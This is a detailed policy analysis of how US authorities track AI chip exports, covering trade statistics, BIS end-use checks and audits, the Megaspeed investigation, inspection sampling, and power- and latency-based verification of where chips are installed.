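According to its annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia billed 18 percent of its $130.5 billion revenue to Singapore, about $23.7 billion, but shipped less than 2 percent there, or under $2.6 billion. Treating the billing figure as deliveries to Singapore would overstate them at least ninefold. Nvidia explained that customers used Singapore to centralize their invoices and that the products almost always went elsewhere.

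In its next annual report, Nvidia switched to sorting revenue by the location of customers' headquarters, so an American company's purchase through a Singapore office now counts as American revenue. The old and new figures therefore can't be compared directly, and a fall in Singapore revenue between the two reports could come entirely from the new method.

Singapore's government has made the same distinction about Megaspeed, a local cloud company that American and Singaporean authorities are investigating over its server purchases. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the chips Megaspeed bought from Nvidia "did not even enter Singapore," according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. If so, Singapore's customs statistics could not have shown where the chips went.

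Re-exports cause a different error, double counting. If accelerators worth $10 million go from Taiwan to Singapore and then on to Malaysia, Taiwan and Singapore together record $20 million of exports. The double counting is especially large for Hong Kong. The American Enterprise Institute notes that UN data treat Hong Kong and mainland China as separate customs territories, so a chip that crosses from one to the other counts as an export. Hong Kong's $61.2 billion of processor imports in 2023, the most of any economy, are therefore a poor measure of how many processors were used there.

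Re-exports can also hide the final destination. The servers in Singapore's 2025 fraud case went from the United States to Singapore and then to Malaysia, and Singapore's government did not know where they ended up, according to Fortune (2025). US export statistics would list such servers under Singapore.

BACI, a widely used international trade database that reconciles exporters' and importers' records, lists Taiwan under "Other Asia, nes" ("not elsewhere specified"), according to World Trade Atlas. A researcher who searches it for Taiwan by name could miss the main source of the world's AI servers.

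Returns and repairs inflate the totals further. If a data center imports 1,000 accelerators, sends 50 faulty ones back to Taiwan and receives 50 replacements, customs may record 1,050 imports even though only 1,000 accelerators are on site. Subtracting the 50 exports corrects the total if both countries record repairs the same way. Some countries leave temporary movements for repair out of their main figures, and others include them.

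Chips may also make extra trips before their first sale. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* notes that a chip can go through several rounds of testing, sometimes in more than one country. Vietnam has such facilities, so an accelerator's arrival there from Taiwan is not suspicious in itself.

### The gap between Malaysian and Chinese records

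Some researchers have nevertheless used trade data to look for smuggling. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) applied mirror statistics to servers. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion.

Smuggling would produce this pattern if sellers disguised the goods when they left Malaysia but Chinese importers declared them correctly. The sellers have a strong reason to lie, and Malaysian officials say both seized shipments had false descriptions. The importers have much less reason to lie, because selling American export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, according to Epoch AI.

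A gap between export and import figures can also have an innocent explanation, because import figures usually go by where goods were made. If a factory in Malaysia builds ordinary servers and sells them to a trader in Hong Kong, who sells them on to Shanghai, Malaysia will record exports to Hong Kong and China will record imports from Malaysia. Comparing Malaysia's recorded exports to China with China's recorded imports from Malaysia will then show a gap.

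To test this explanation, an investigator could add up Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong, Singapore and other trading hubs. If the total were much less than $3.2 billion, resale through those hubs could not explain the gap. If it were larger, the investigator would need to know what kind of servers were exported. Very expensive servers would support the smuggling explanation, because ordinary ones cost far less.

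Juniewicz describes the data as "consistent with" smuggling, which is as strong a claim as the data support. Smuggling is a good candidate explanation for a gap this large, but the totals are not enough to identify any particular chip as smuggled.

At the prices used above, $3.2 billion would buy between 63,000 and 143,000 accelerators. The number could be lower, because smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. If Chinese importers paid double and declared that price, the range would fall to between 31,000 and 71,000.

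Epoch AI's earlier smuggling study used different evidence and estimated a much larger total of 466,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure was between 211,000 and 1,086,000. Researchers made one estimate from alleged cases of diversion and another from reports about sellers in China, then combined them by running many simulations with different assumptions. They were least certain about the share of diversion that becomes known, which they assumed was between 10 and 80 percent.

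Even if the whole Malaysian gap consisted of accelerators at the lowest price, it would account for less than a third of the smuggling study's central estimate. The two results are compatible, but they only weakly support each other because the study's range is so wide that most plausible gaps would have fit within it.

### Looking at individual shipments

Commercial trade databases can be more informative than national totals when they describe each shipment. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched such records for restricted Nvidia chips. It identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

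These records are more specific than a gap between two countries' totals because they name the chips. But C4ADS could find only shipments whose papers mentioned a restricted chip, so it would miss servers described as "electric components". C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. The shipments it found total about 0.4 percent of the gap between the Malaysian and Chinese figures.

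A few transactions also strongly affect the result. Tom's Hardware reports that one Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025. Those chips seem to be part of the $13.4 million, and if so, that day accounts for almost two-thirds of it. The case for a "consistent pattern" therefore depends more on the number of shipments than on their combined value.

The records for some of the most valuable shipments also listed no weight, freight cost or insurance cost, and their declared values were suspiciously round numbers. Careless paperwork can produce the same warning signs, but an investigator with thousands of records to check could sensibly start with these.

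### A worldwide estimate

Epoch AI has also used customs records to estimate where the world's AI chips have gone. Its AI Chip Imports database, launched in October 2026, combines trade figures from many countries with data on domestic production, because chips that Chinese companies make and use at home never appear in customs records. Epoch AI estimates China's share of the world's AI computing power since 2022 at about 10 percent, including the chips China makes itself.

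The American share was between 60 and 63 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill. The increase is consistent with American spending on data centers, which the Federal Reserve (2026) expected to exceed half a trillion dollars in 2025.

This kind of estimate is fairly reliable for the United States, where importers have little reason to disguise AI servers, but less reliable for China. Epoch AI's smuggling study estimated that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's total computing power, and falsely declared chips are hard to find in customs data. Missing a large fraction of them would understate China's share, though counting them could not plausibly reverse the American lead.

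### Data centers, factories and Chinese tenants

The main alternative explanation to smuggling is that Malaysia uses the many servers it imports. Companies have put more than 184.7 billion ringgit (about $43.6 billion) into data centers there since 2021, according to The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem* (2025). Some of this money pays for land, buildings and power equipment instead of servers, and investment figures can include unfinished projects. Still, spending on this scale could account for very large imports.

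Malaysia also builds servers. Wiwynn, a Taiwanese manufacturer, began mass production of server racks in the state of Johor in 2023 and opened a motherboard line in 2024, according to a July report from TrendForce (2025), a market-research firm. Super Micro's new capacity in Johor began shipping by the end of 2024 and can produce up to 5,000 racks a month. If only a tenth of those racks held four eight-chip servers each, Super Micro would need 16,000 accelerators a month. They would count as Malaysian imports even if every finished rack were exported.

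Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia jumped in December 2023, soon after the United States tightened its chip controls on China, according to an account of trade data that TrendForce (2025) relayed. Smugglers looking for a new route could have caused the jump, but so could a factory that had just begun mass production. In early 2025, buyers were also stocking up before a planned US rule that would have limited chip sales to most countries, which may have contributed to the increase in that period. The US government withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before it was due to take effect.

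Large Chinese technology companies lease about 65 percent of the data center capacity in Johor, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. Chips in those data centers can serve Chinese companies without leaving Malaysia. This was generally legal until the US rule of November 2026, as long as other restrictions did not bar the customers or their uses.

*Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that rented capacity abroad provided roughly a fifth of China's AI computing power as of November 2026. In April, ChinaTalk had put the share at more than a third. Its analysts changed their model between the two estimates, so the lower figure isn't evidence that Chinese companies had moved away from rented chips, and the size of the revision shows how uncertain such estimates are.

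The trade figures suggest that most of the servers Malaysia imported did not go on to China as undeclared exports. Taiwan's shipments to Malaysia in just January, March and April 2025 came to about $5.7 billion, well above the $3.2 billion gap for all of 2024 and 2025. This comparison is not conclusive, because servers that neither Malaysia nor China recorded correctly would not appear in the gap. But smuggling could explain most of Malaysia's imports only if neither country correctly recorded a great deal of it.

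Real growth does not rule out smuggling, however, because another hundred servers attract little attention in a country with a large data-center industry. Malaysia is also one of the top destinations for China's exports of computing equipment, according to DGAP, a German foreign-policy think tank, so its total computer imports include many goods that American export controls were never meant to stop.

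In principle, analysts could subtract everything they can explain:

unexplained chips = imports − exports − chips in data centers − chips in warehouses and factories

The number of unexplained accelerators is very sensitive to errors in the import estimate. Suppose investigators could account for 35,000 accelerators from Taiwan's March 2025 shipments. If all the trade was AI servers, the high price would leave about 2,000 accelerators unexplained and the low price about 49,000. The smaller gap might be a rounding error, but the larger one would mean a major smuggling operation. Better evidence about buildings and electricity use would improve the count of installed chips but would not fix the uncertainty about price.

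### Following up a sudden change

Customs statistics are a poor way to check one buyer's order. A hundred servers at $281,000 each cost about $28 million, or 1.5 percent of Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia in March 2025. The reported monthly figure rose by about $870 million from March to April, some thirty times the value of the order, so the totals would have looked much the same whether all 100 servers arrived or none did.

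The statistics are more useful for deciding where to look. An increase from $402 million to $1.87 billion in a year is too large for classification errors alone to explain, so officials had good reason to ask what Malaysia was importing. They could request the customs records behind the total, which identify the companies that exported the servers from Taiwan and those that declared them on arrival in Malaysia. Investigators could then ask the importers for serial numbers and the addresses of their data centers.

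The American rule of November 2026 will make the next figures harder to interpret. A fall in Malaysian server imports in early 2027 might mean that smugglers had lost their supply, that legitimate buyers were waiting for licenses, or that both had bought early. Changes in neighboring countries' imports would help distinguish these explanations. Vietnam is not among the five countries in the new rule, and C4ADS has already found restricted chips moving through it. If Vietnam's server imports rose by about as much as Malaysia's fell, and nobody had opened a large data center or server factory there, investigators would have reason to question Vietnam's importers.

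## End-use checks and inspections

Records can show where a server was supposed to go, but someone has to visit to see whether it is there. The US government calls such a visit an end-use check. BIS officials make a pre-license check before the agency decides on an export, to find out whether the foreign buyer exists and is a plausible user. They make a post-shipment verification after the goods have left, to locate them and see how the buyer is using them.

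### How BIS chooses and conducts a check

Export compliance specialists at BIS propose the checks and supervisors approve them. Export control officers, who work from US embassies and consulates, make most of the visits. The fullest public account of the process is in the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), a study of checks related to Russia and Belarus:

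1. A specialist searches shipping records, license files and intelligence reports for a risky shipment, buyer or destination.
2. The specialist notifies the foreign government or the company and tries to get the shipping papers from the exporter. The officer arranges a date with the US embassy and the host government.
3. The officer visits the shipment's final destination, accounts for the goods, checks how the buyer uses them and collects evidence such as photographs.
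4. The officer writes a trip report and recommends a rating, which the specialist enters in BIS's case system.
5. A supervisor sets the final rating.

BIS does not select shipments for checks very systematically. It issues targeting guidelines every year, but most of the eight specialists the auditors interviewed did not know about them or did not use them. One specialist searched the past 12 months of shipments, while another went back as far as five years. The specialists searched millions of records by hand, which a senior BIS official compared to looking for a needle in a haystack. The inspector general had already reported inconsistent selection methods in 2020, and BIS responded with guides that explained only how to enter data.

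Avellar and Grunewald recommend that a company give inspectors an inventory with serial numbers, a map of its racks and its receiving logs before a visit. The inspectors can then pick machines at random from the inventory, check their serial numbers and confirm that they work. Even without an inventory, inspectors can see whether a building that is supposed to hold 10,000 chips has room for only 1,000.

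### What host governments must allow

To enter a company's building in another country, a BIS officer needs the company's consent and usually the host government's. BIS's main leverage is its power to restrict the company's future purchases.

China's arrangement with the United States for end-use checks dates from 2004. The US Bureau of Industry and Security sends its requests to China's Ministry of Commerce, which schedules the visits and sends an official along. The ministry can therefore block a check by not setting a date, and it did so for long periods.

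BIS responded in October 2022 by giving foreign governments 60 days to enable a check, Axelrod (2023), who then ran export enforcement at BIS, told Congress. If a government misses the deadline, BIS may put the unchecked company on its public Unverified List, and after another 60 days it can move the company to the much more restrictive Entity List.

The threat seems to have worked. BIS approved 62 post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2022 and 238 in fiscal 2023, which began a week before the new policy. In December 2022 it took more than 20 Chinese organizations off the Unverified List after completing checks on them. China also lifted its pandemic travel restrictions that winter, so the deadline may not be the only reason for the increase in checks.

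Sixty days' notice matters little for a chipmaking machine that fills a room, but a company can move a rack of servers in an afternoon. A check arranged this far ahead is better evidence of where the servers were on the day of the visit than of where they usually are.

Singapore does not enforce American export controls, but its police have accompanied agents from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November 2026 that the two countries were working out a way for the United States to enforce its own controls there, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. He also said that Singapore had not received all the information it had requested from American officials.

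### What follows a failed check

| Rating | What the officer found | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The buyer is using the goods as the rules and any license require | Nothing |
| Unfavorable | Signs of diversion, unauthorized use or another violation | An entry on BIS's internal watch list and a lead for its investigators |
| Unverified | No answer, because the company did not cooperate or the officer could not find it or the goods | An entry on the watch list and possibly on the Unverified List |

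If a company is on the internal watch list, BIS will only look harder at its next license application. The public lists affect trade directly. Kurland (2024), another BIS enforcement official, told a Senate committee that the Unverified List restricts the use of license exceptions, which let some goods ship without a license, and requires extra recordkeeping. Exporters need a license to sell to a company on the Entity List, and BIS is likely to refuse it.

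BIS conducted 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. It rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. Fewer than 6 percent found signs of a violation, and another 14 percent were inconclusive. BIS cited the combined share, almost 20 percent, as proof that the checks were effective. These rates do not apply to exports in general, because the checks targeted suspicious shipments.

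BIS often did not carry out the required follow-up. It opened no investigative lead for seven of the 38 unfavorable checks. It left 15 of the 94 unverified parties off the watch list and added another 19 only after the auditors asked about them. The slowest entry took 706 days. One company did not answer BIS's request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to have received the goods. An officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover.

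The records of the visits are also often incomplete. The auditors examined 157 of the checks and found that 111 files lacked shipping papers or evidence from the site. Specialists could supply more documents for 79 of these but could not find even the trip report for seven. If one of those buyers later comes under suspicion, investigators will not be able to determine what the officer saw.

### Capacity and staffing

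The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025*. That is about 23 percent more than its yearly average in fiscal 2022 and 2023. The total covers every kind of product BIS controls, from firearms to chemicals, and the report does not give a separate figure for AI chips.

Only 54 of the checks took place before BIS granted a license. BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar 2025, so it made roughly one pre-license visit for every 565 applications. Such a visit might have revealed that the two installers named in Nvidia's applications for China had empty offices.

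Export control officers made about 88 percent of the checks, or some 1,620. BIS told the inspector general that in fiscal 2022 and 2023 it had 11 such officers and one analyst, in ten locations. Two special agents based in the United States also traveled to countries outside the officers' areas. If there were still 11 officers in 2025, each made an average of about 147 checks, or nearly three a week, in addition to traveling and writing reports. Congress has since provided money to hire more.

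BIS does not necessarily station its officers where the chips go. Grunewald reports in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that BIS had a single officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia. That area includes four of the five countries covered by the November 2026 chip rule.

Some regions have had no officer at all. BIS may borrow staff there from the International Trade Administration, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a report on firearms by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The International Trade Administration is also part of the Commerce Department, but its main job is to promote American exports. An employee might introduce an American company to a foreign distributor and later have to inspect that distributor, knowing that a bad result could end the sales. The same conflict would arise with a server reseller. GAO found no guidance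 on how to keep the two duties apart and no assurance that the borrowed staff were qualified. Commerce agreed with GAO's recommendations.

GAO's second report titled *Export Controls* (June 2025) records that funded positions at BIS rose from 403 in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024, while the agency's funding roughly doubled. Few of those positions involve inspections abroad. Since 2016, BIS had worked out its staffing needs one budget at a time rather than planning its workforce as a whole. Commerce agreed that it needed a long-term plan, but in December 2025 it told GAO that it would not respond further to the recommendations.

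### The audit of checks in China and Hong Kong

In June 2026 the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General published a separate study of China and Hong Kong, *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts*. It examined all 642 post-shipment verifications that BIS had approved over five fiscal years.

| Fiscal year | Exports | Verifications | Exports per verification |
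|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,300 |

Over the five years, BIS approved one verification for about every 14,600 exports. The annual share ranged from 0.003 to 0.013 percent, which the auditors described only as less than 1 percent of the items exported each year.

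This ratio understates BIS's coverage because the export total includes goods that nobody needs to inspect. BIS made this objection to the Russia audit, noting that most American exports are outside its authority and that farm goods do not need a national security check. A better measure would divide the checks by exports of controlled goods alone, but the auditors did not publish that figure.

The findings about delays do not depend on the export total. Of the 642 verifications, 99 were still open in BIS's case system months or years later. Officers had never carried out 23 of these, so BIS completed at most 619. For the other 76, specialists missed the deadline for submitting results to a supervisor, which is ten days for a favorable result and five for any other. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, and eight for at least two years.

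In five of the 76 late files, the results called for a preliminary investigation that specialists had not started. In 13 cases, they had not put Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results on the watch list, so those parties could apply for new licenses without extra scrutiny. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. A supervisor partly blamed the case system, which cannot send reminders, so someone has to open each file to see whether it is overdue.

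The 23 missed checks concerned goods worth $1.75 million in total. BIS had their descriptions redacted, but $1.75 million would buy fewer than ten AI servers at the prices of those seized in Malaysia. The missed checks are therefore much stronger evidence of poor management than of a large loss of chips.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, agreed with both of the auditors' recommendations, to monitor each check from approval to closure and to report regularly on overdue ones. But he rejected the finding that BIS had not taken "adequate action" to enforce controls on China, arguing that checks are only one part of enforcement. He also wrote that the current administration was fixing the previous administration's weaknesses. The inspector general replied that checks are BIS's primary means of verifying that buyers have not diverted goods.

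The auditors did not assess BIS's prosecutions or penalties, so their conclusion about enforcement as a whole was too broad. But BIS can penalize a violation only after someone notices it. The audit period also ended in September 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about later checks.

### How many servers an inspector should check

In the Russia audit, the inspector general also recommended that BIS work out how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS refused, arguing that an arbitrary number would make staff rush. That is a reasonable worry about quotas, but BIS need not choose the number arbitrarily.

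Suppose a share *f* of a buyer's servers is missing and an inspector checks *n* of them at random against the list. Each check has a chance of 1 − *f* of finding the right server in place, so:

chance of finding at least one gap = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5 percent of the servers are missing, an inspector who checks 59 at random has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁹) of finding at least one missing. The inspector needs about 59 checks whether the buyer has 2,000 servers or 200,000. A small site needs fewer, because each server found in place noticeably raises the share missing among those left to check. With five missing out of 100, 45 checks are enough.

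The formula assumes that the inspector always recognizes a false item, meaning a machine that is not the one on the list. Prosecutors have alleged a case in which inspectors did not have genuine machines in front of them. In March 2026 the US government charged three men, including a co-founder of the server builder Super Micro, with conspiring to export $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. The indictment alleges that participants showed inspectors stand-in equipment. The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, was an executive and board member at Super Micro. He has denied the charges, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reports. The company is not a defendant and says it has cooperated fully with American officials, according to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?*

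If stand-ins fill all the gaps and the inspector recognizes a stand-in only half the time, each check is half as likely to reveal a problem. The chance of finding at least one after 59 checks falls to 1 − 0.975⁵⁹, or about 78 percent. Getting back to 95 percent takes twice as many checks:

| Share missing | Checks for a 95 percent chance, if the inspector recognizes every false item | The same, if the inspector recognizes half |
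|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 299 | 598 |
| 5 percent | 59 | 119 |
| 10 percent | 29 | 59 |
| 20 percent | 14 | 29 |

Checking more items helps only if the inspector has some chance of recognizing a fake. An inspector who cannot tell a particular kind of fake from a real server will miss it every time. Better training or a test of whether the machine works would then help more than a larger sample.

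A more common problem is that missing servers cluster at particular sites. Suppose a company has 2,000 servers spread evenly over 20 data centers, and all 100 servers at one site, or 5 percent of the total, are missing. An officer who picks one site at random and checks 59 servers there has only a 5 percent chance of finding the gap, because the other 19 sites have all their servers. Checking three servers at every site would be certain to find it, but this requires 20 trips, possibly in several countries, and BIS can make only a limited number of trips.

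An inspection can find nothing wrong even when many chips are missing. If 59 random checks turn up no problems, the inspector can be fairly confident that less than 5 percent of the servers are missing. But if the buyer has 10,000 eight-chip servers, nearly 4,000 accelerators could still be missing.

Inspectors can sample only from what someone has declared. Avellar and Grunewald note that the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on inspections of individual nuclear facilities in the 1980s and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons program. Chips that enter a country under a false description will not be on any list that BIS can use.

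### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, bought up to $13 billion worth of Nvidia servers, according to records cited by CBS News. US officials suspect that some of them went to China. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments took the unusual step of publishing a timeline of an investigation still under way. The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* reported these events:

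- In 2024, Commerce noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation.
- In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025, US agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials made an in-person end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, who was then its chief executive. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the same month.
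- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the statement announces no charges and does not identify the items involved or the rules Megaspeed may have broken. There has been no public finding that the company violated export controls, according to NDTV's *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026).

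The visit established that Megaspeed was a real company with premises and a chief executive whom agents could question. BIS could not establish as much about the absent company in Hong Kong. The Justice Department took over afterwards, so the visit presumably did not satisfy the agents.

The visit to Megaspeed's Singapore offices probably did not settle where the servers were. If, as Wong has said, the chips never entered Singapore, agents there could examine contracts and ask questions but had no servers to count. In principle, 59 random checks could have tested for a 5 percent loss across everything Megaspeed owned, but the agents would have needed a complete list of serial numbers and access to data centers in at least two other countries. Megaspeed says it has cooperated with US inspections, so agents may have visited other sites, but neither department has published a count.

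Interviews are reliable only if the people questioned answer accurately. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company.

In early 2026, Indonesian police searched premises of Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the FBI's request. An unnamed Indonesian official told The Straits Times that police found no GPUs, and server racks that nobody seemed to have unpacked (*Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, 2026). He said investigators believed that much of the hardware had gone on to China. The empty racks are decent evidence that no one had installed chips at that site, but they do not show where the chips went, because the subsidiary also used other premises.

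Malaysia's trade ministry has visited data centers used by Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's affiliate there. The ministry said publicly that the visits were routine and did not mean it had cleared the company, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. Malaysian officials are now comparing the chips that came in with any that left. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to make a full inventory of its GPUs. An inventory matched against Nvidia's serial numbers would be the best evidence so far, provided someone other than Megaspeed can check it.

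On November 23, 2026, 17 months after the visit, BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, citing a risk of diversion. A week earlier, Senator Maria Cantwell had written to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, accusing his department of delaying restrictions despite repeated warnings, MeriTalk reported. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, which had probably limited the harm by then, but a supplier's own ban does not bind resellers or other server builders.

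### Claims that Commerce held back cases

Some former officials say the delay was part of a pattern, and four of them spoke anonymously to CBS News in November 2026. One said BIS's enforcement officers had found suspicious activity at sites in Southeast Asia where Nvidia chips had arrived, and that the department's leaders did nothing about it, according to *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*.

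In December, CBS News reported more specific claims. A source said officials had cut back 50 or 60 investigations involving Nvidia chips and outside companies after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives. Sources accused both Lutnick and Kessler of regularly blocking the examination of suspect buyers, including Megaspeed. They said investigators became so frustrated that they took cases to the FBI, including the one against people at Super Micro.

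A spokesman for Lutnick called any allegation that he interfered in cases "completely false." Neither Commerce officials nor Nvidia responded to CBS News' request for comment on the December report. The department points to its enforcement record, with BIS reporting about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. In their joint statement on Megaspeed, the two departments said that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations.

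These facts contradict the insiders less directly than they might seem to. The largest penalty BIS lists for 2025, $95 million, was for chip-design software and hardware, not AI chips. Criminal charges come from the Justice Department, where the insiders say the cases went. BIS describes itself as a co-leader of the Super Micro investigation, which could be true whether or not the insiders are right.

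The insiders' claims have weaknesses too. The sources are all anonymous, some may have contributed to both reports, and people who leave or quarrel with an agency may exaggerate its faults. One claim also seems wrong. Sources told CBS News that the department had added no companies to its blacklist for 18 months, but the Federal Register shows additions on October 9, 2025, about 13 months before Megaspeed was added. A 13-month gap is still unusual, and it is the part of the insiders' account that outsiders can confirm. They would need BIS's internal files to check whether officials ordered particular cases closed.

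If the claims are even partly true, more inspectors would not have been enough, because officers had found the problem but lacked the support to act on it.

### Government inspectors, sellers and outside auditors

BIS could leave some visits to sellers, who would inspect their own customers, or to private firms accredited by the US government.

| | Cost | Access | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS officers | High per visit, at public expense | Need the consent of the host government and the company | No stake in the sale, but subject to political pressure |
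| Sellers' own staff | Low, where engineers already visit to install and repair machines | Through sales and service contracts | Want the next order |
| Accredited auditors | Moderate, at the importer's expense | As a condition of the export | No stake in the sale, but want the importer to hire them again |

Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective but costly and invasive. They would reserve it for high-risk exports and cases where a cheaper method, such as video or a location signal from the chip, has revealed something odd.

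Sellers' staff know the equipment best and can act quickly, as Nvidia did when it stopped selling to Megaspeed. But a seller may lose a sale by investigating a good customer, and can more easily claim ignorance if it never asks. US rules forbid companies from deliberately avoiding information, though this is hard to prove. A more basic difficulty is that a seller's inspectors can hardly be expected to police the people they report to, and the accused in the Super Micro prosecution include a senior executive of the company that built the servers.

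Outside auditors are meant to solve the shortage of officers and the seller's conflict of interest, but no accreditation system for them exists yet. Grunewald describes a proposal that would require importers of certain goods to hire a BIS-approved firm, such as an accounting firm or a testing and inspection company. The firm would visit data centers at random, check whether the number of servers was about right, and examine a few closely. BIS would approve each audit plan and could penalize a firm that did not follow it. BIS could impose the requirement through licenses, or exempt buyers from licensing if they accept audits.

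Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year, or roughly $3,000 each. That is $2.50 per chip, a trivial amount for chips that sell for tens of thousands of dollars. But 840 inspections a year is almost half the number BIS carried out worldwide for all products in fiscal 2025, so its present officers could not do the work.

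The estimate assumes that auditors visit large sites more often. This is efficient, because one trip covers more chips, but it leaves small sites nearly unwatched. If auditors chose sites strictly in proportion to size, a site with 200 of the million chips would have only about an 8 percent chance of a visit in six months:

1 − (1 − 0.0002)⁴²⁰ ≈ 8 percent

A smuggler would benefit from buying through many small companies. Auditors could respond by setting a minimum number of visits to small sites, but this would raise the inspection cost per chip.

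The larger weakness is that the importer chooses and pays the auditor. An importer with something to hide will look for a lenient firm, and firms that want repeat business may be lenient. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) advises anyone judging an audit to ask who supplied the information and what pressures they were under. The same questions apply to Megaspeed's inventory, since Megaspeed hired the law firm. BIS could reduce the problem by assigning auditors itself or by having its own officers repeat a few inspections chosen at random.

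A license condition can oblige a buyer to admit an accredited auditor, but the host government may still object. China, which insists on arranging BIS's own visits, would probably not let private firms count chips in its data centers on behalf of the US government. The system therefore looks most promising in Southeast Asia and the Gulf, where governments want American chips and so have reason to accept the terms. Grunewald estimates that BIS would need six to 14 full-time staff to run the system, though he calls the estimate highly uncertain. BIS had about that many export control officers for the whole world in 2023.

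## Confirming where delivered chips are installed

Unlike chips still in their crates, running chips use electricity and respond to messages over a network, so a checker can learn something about them without visiting.

### Power and buildings

The simplest check is whether the buyer has enough electricity to run the chips. Take the 35,000 GB300 chips that the United States authorized for G42 in the United Arab Emirates, which would fill about 486 racks. Server makers' specifications put a full rack at roughly 130 to 140 kilowatts. Using the middle of that range:

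486 × 135 kilowatts ≈ 66 megawatts

If cooling and other overheads add a quarter, the site needs about 82 megawatts.

In May 2025, G42, OpenAI, Nvidia and other companies announced a data center in Abu Dhabi and said they expected its first 200 megawatts in 2026. That would power about 85,000 GB300s, so a claim that 35,000 were running there would be plausible. A claim that the site already held all 500,000 chips in the UAE's reported annual plan would be implausible, because they would need about 1.2 gigawatts.

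Spare capacity doesn't show that the chips are installed, since the building could be half empty or full of someone else's machines. Electricity use is better evidence, but chips draw less power when they have less work. An average draw of 49 megawatts could come from 35,000 GB300s at 60 percent of their maximum power, or from 21,000 at maximum power.

Outsiders rarely see a data center's electricity bills, but they can sometimes find its grid connection agreement, which caps the power it can draw. Building permits, and pollution permits for backup generators, often list the size of the equipment. These documents describe what a company plans to build, while satellite images show what it has built so far, including the cooling units outside. The number and size of those units indicate how much heat the building can remove.

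Epoch AI combines this kind of evidence in its Frontier Data Centers project, which began in November 2025 with large American sites. It estimates cooling capacity from the fans visible in satellite images, but warns that the true figure can be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, depending on how fast the fans run. For a site estimated at 82 megawatts, the range would be 41 to 164 megawatts, enough for 17,500 to 70,000 GB300s. Permits and company statements can narrow that range.

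Even a much narrower range would not reveal a modest diversion, because a site missing 5 percent of the 35,000 chips would need only about 4 megawatts less. The method is also weaker in countries that publish few permits, such as the Gulf states. Malaysia's planned disclosure of power use would help if it covered individual sites.

### Timing a chip's reply

Delay-based location verification estimates how far a chip is from a server at a known place, called a landmark. It works in four steps:

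1. The manufacturer builds a secret cryptographic key into each chip.
2. The landmark sends the chip a new random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. No other chip can produce that signature, and because the number is new, nobody can reuse an old reply.
4. The landmark checks the signature and records how long the reply took.

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and no signal in the fiber can go faster. The signal has to go there and back, so:

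maximum distance = reply time in milliseconds × 200 kilometers ÷ 2

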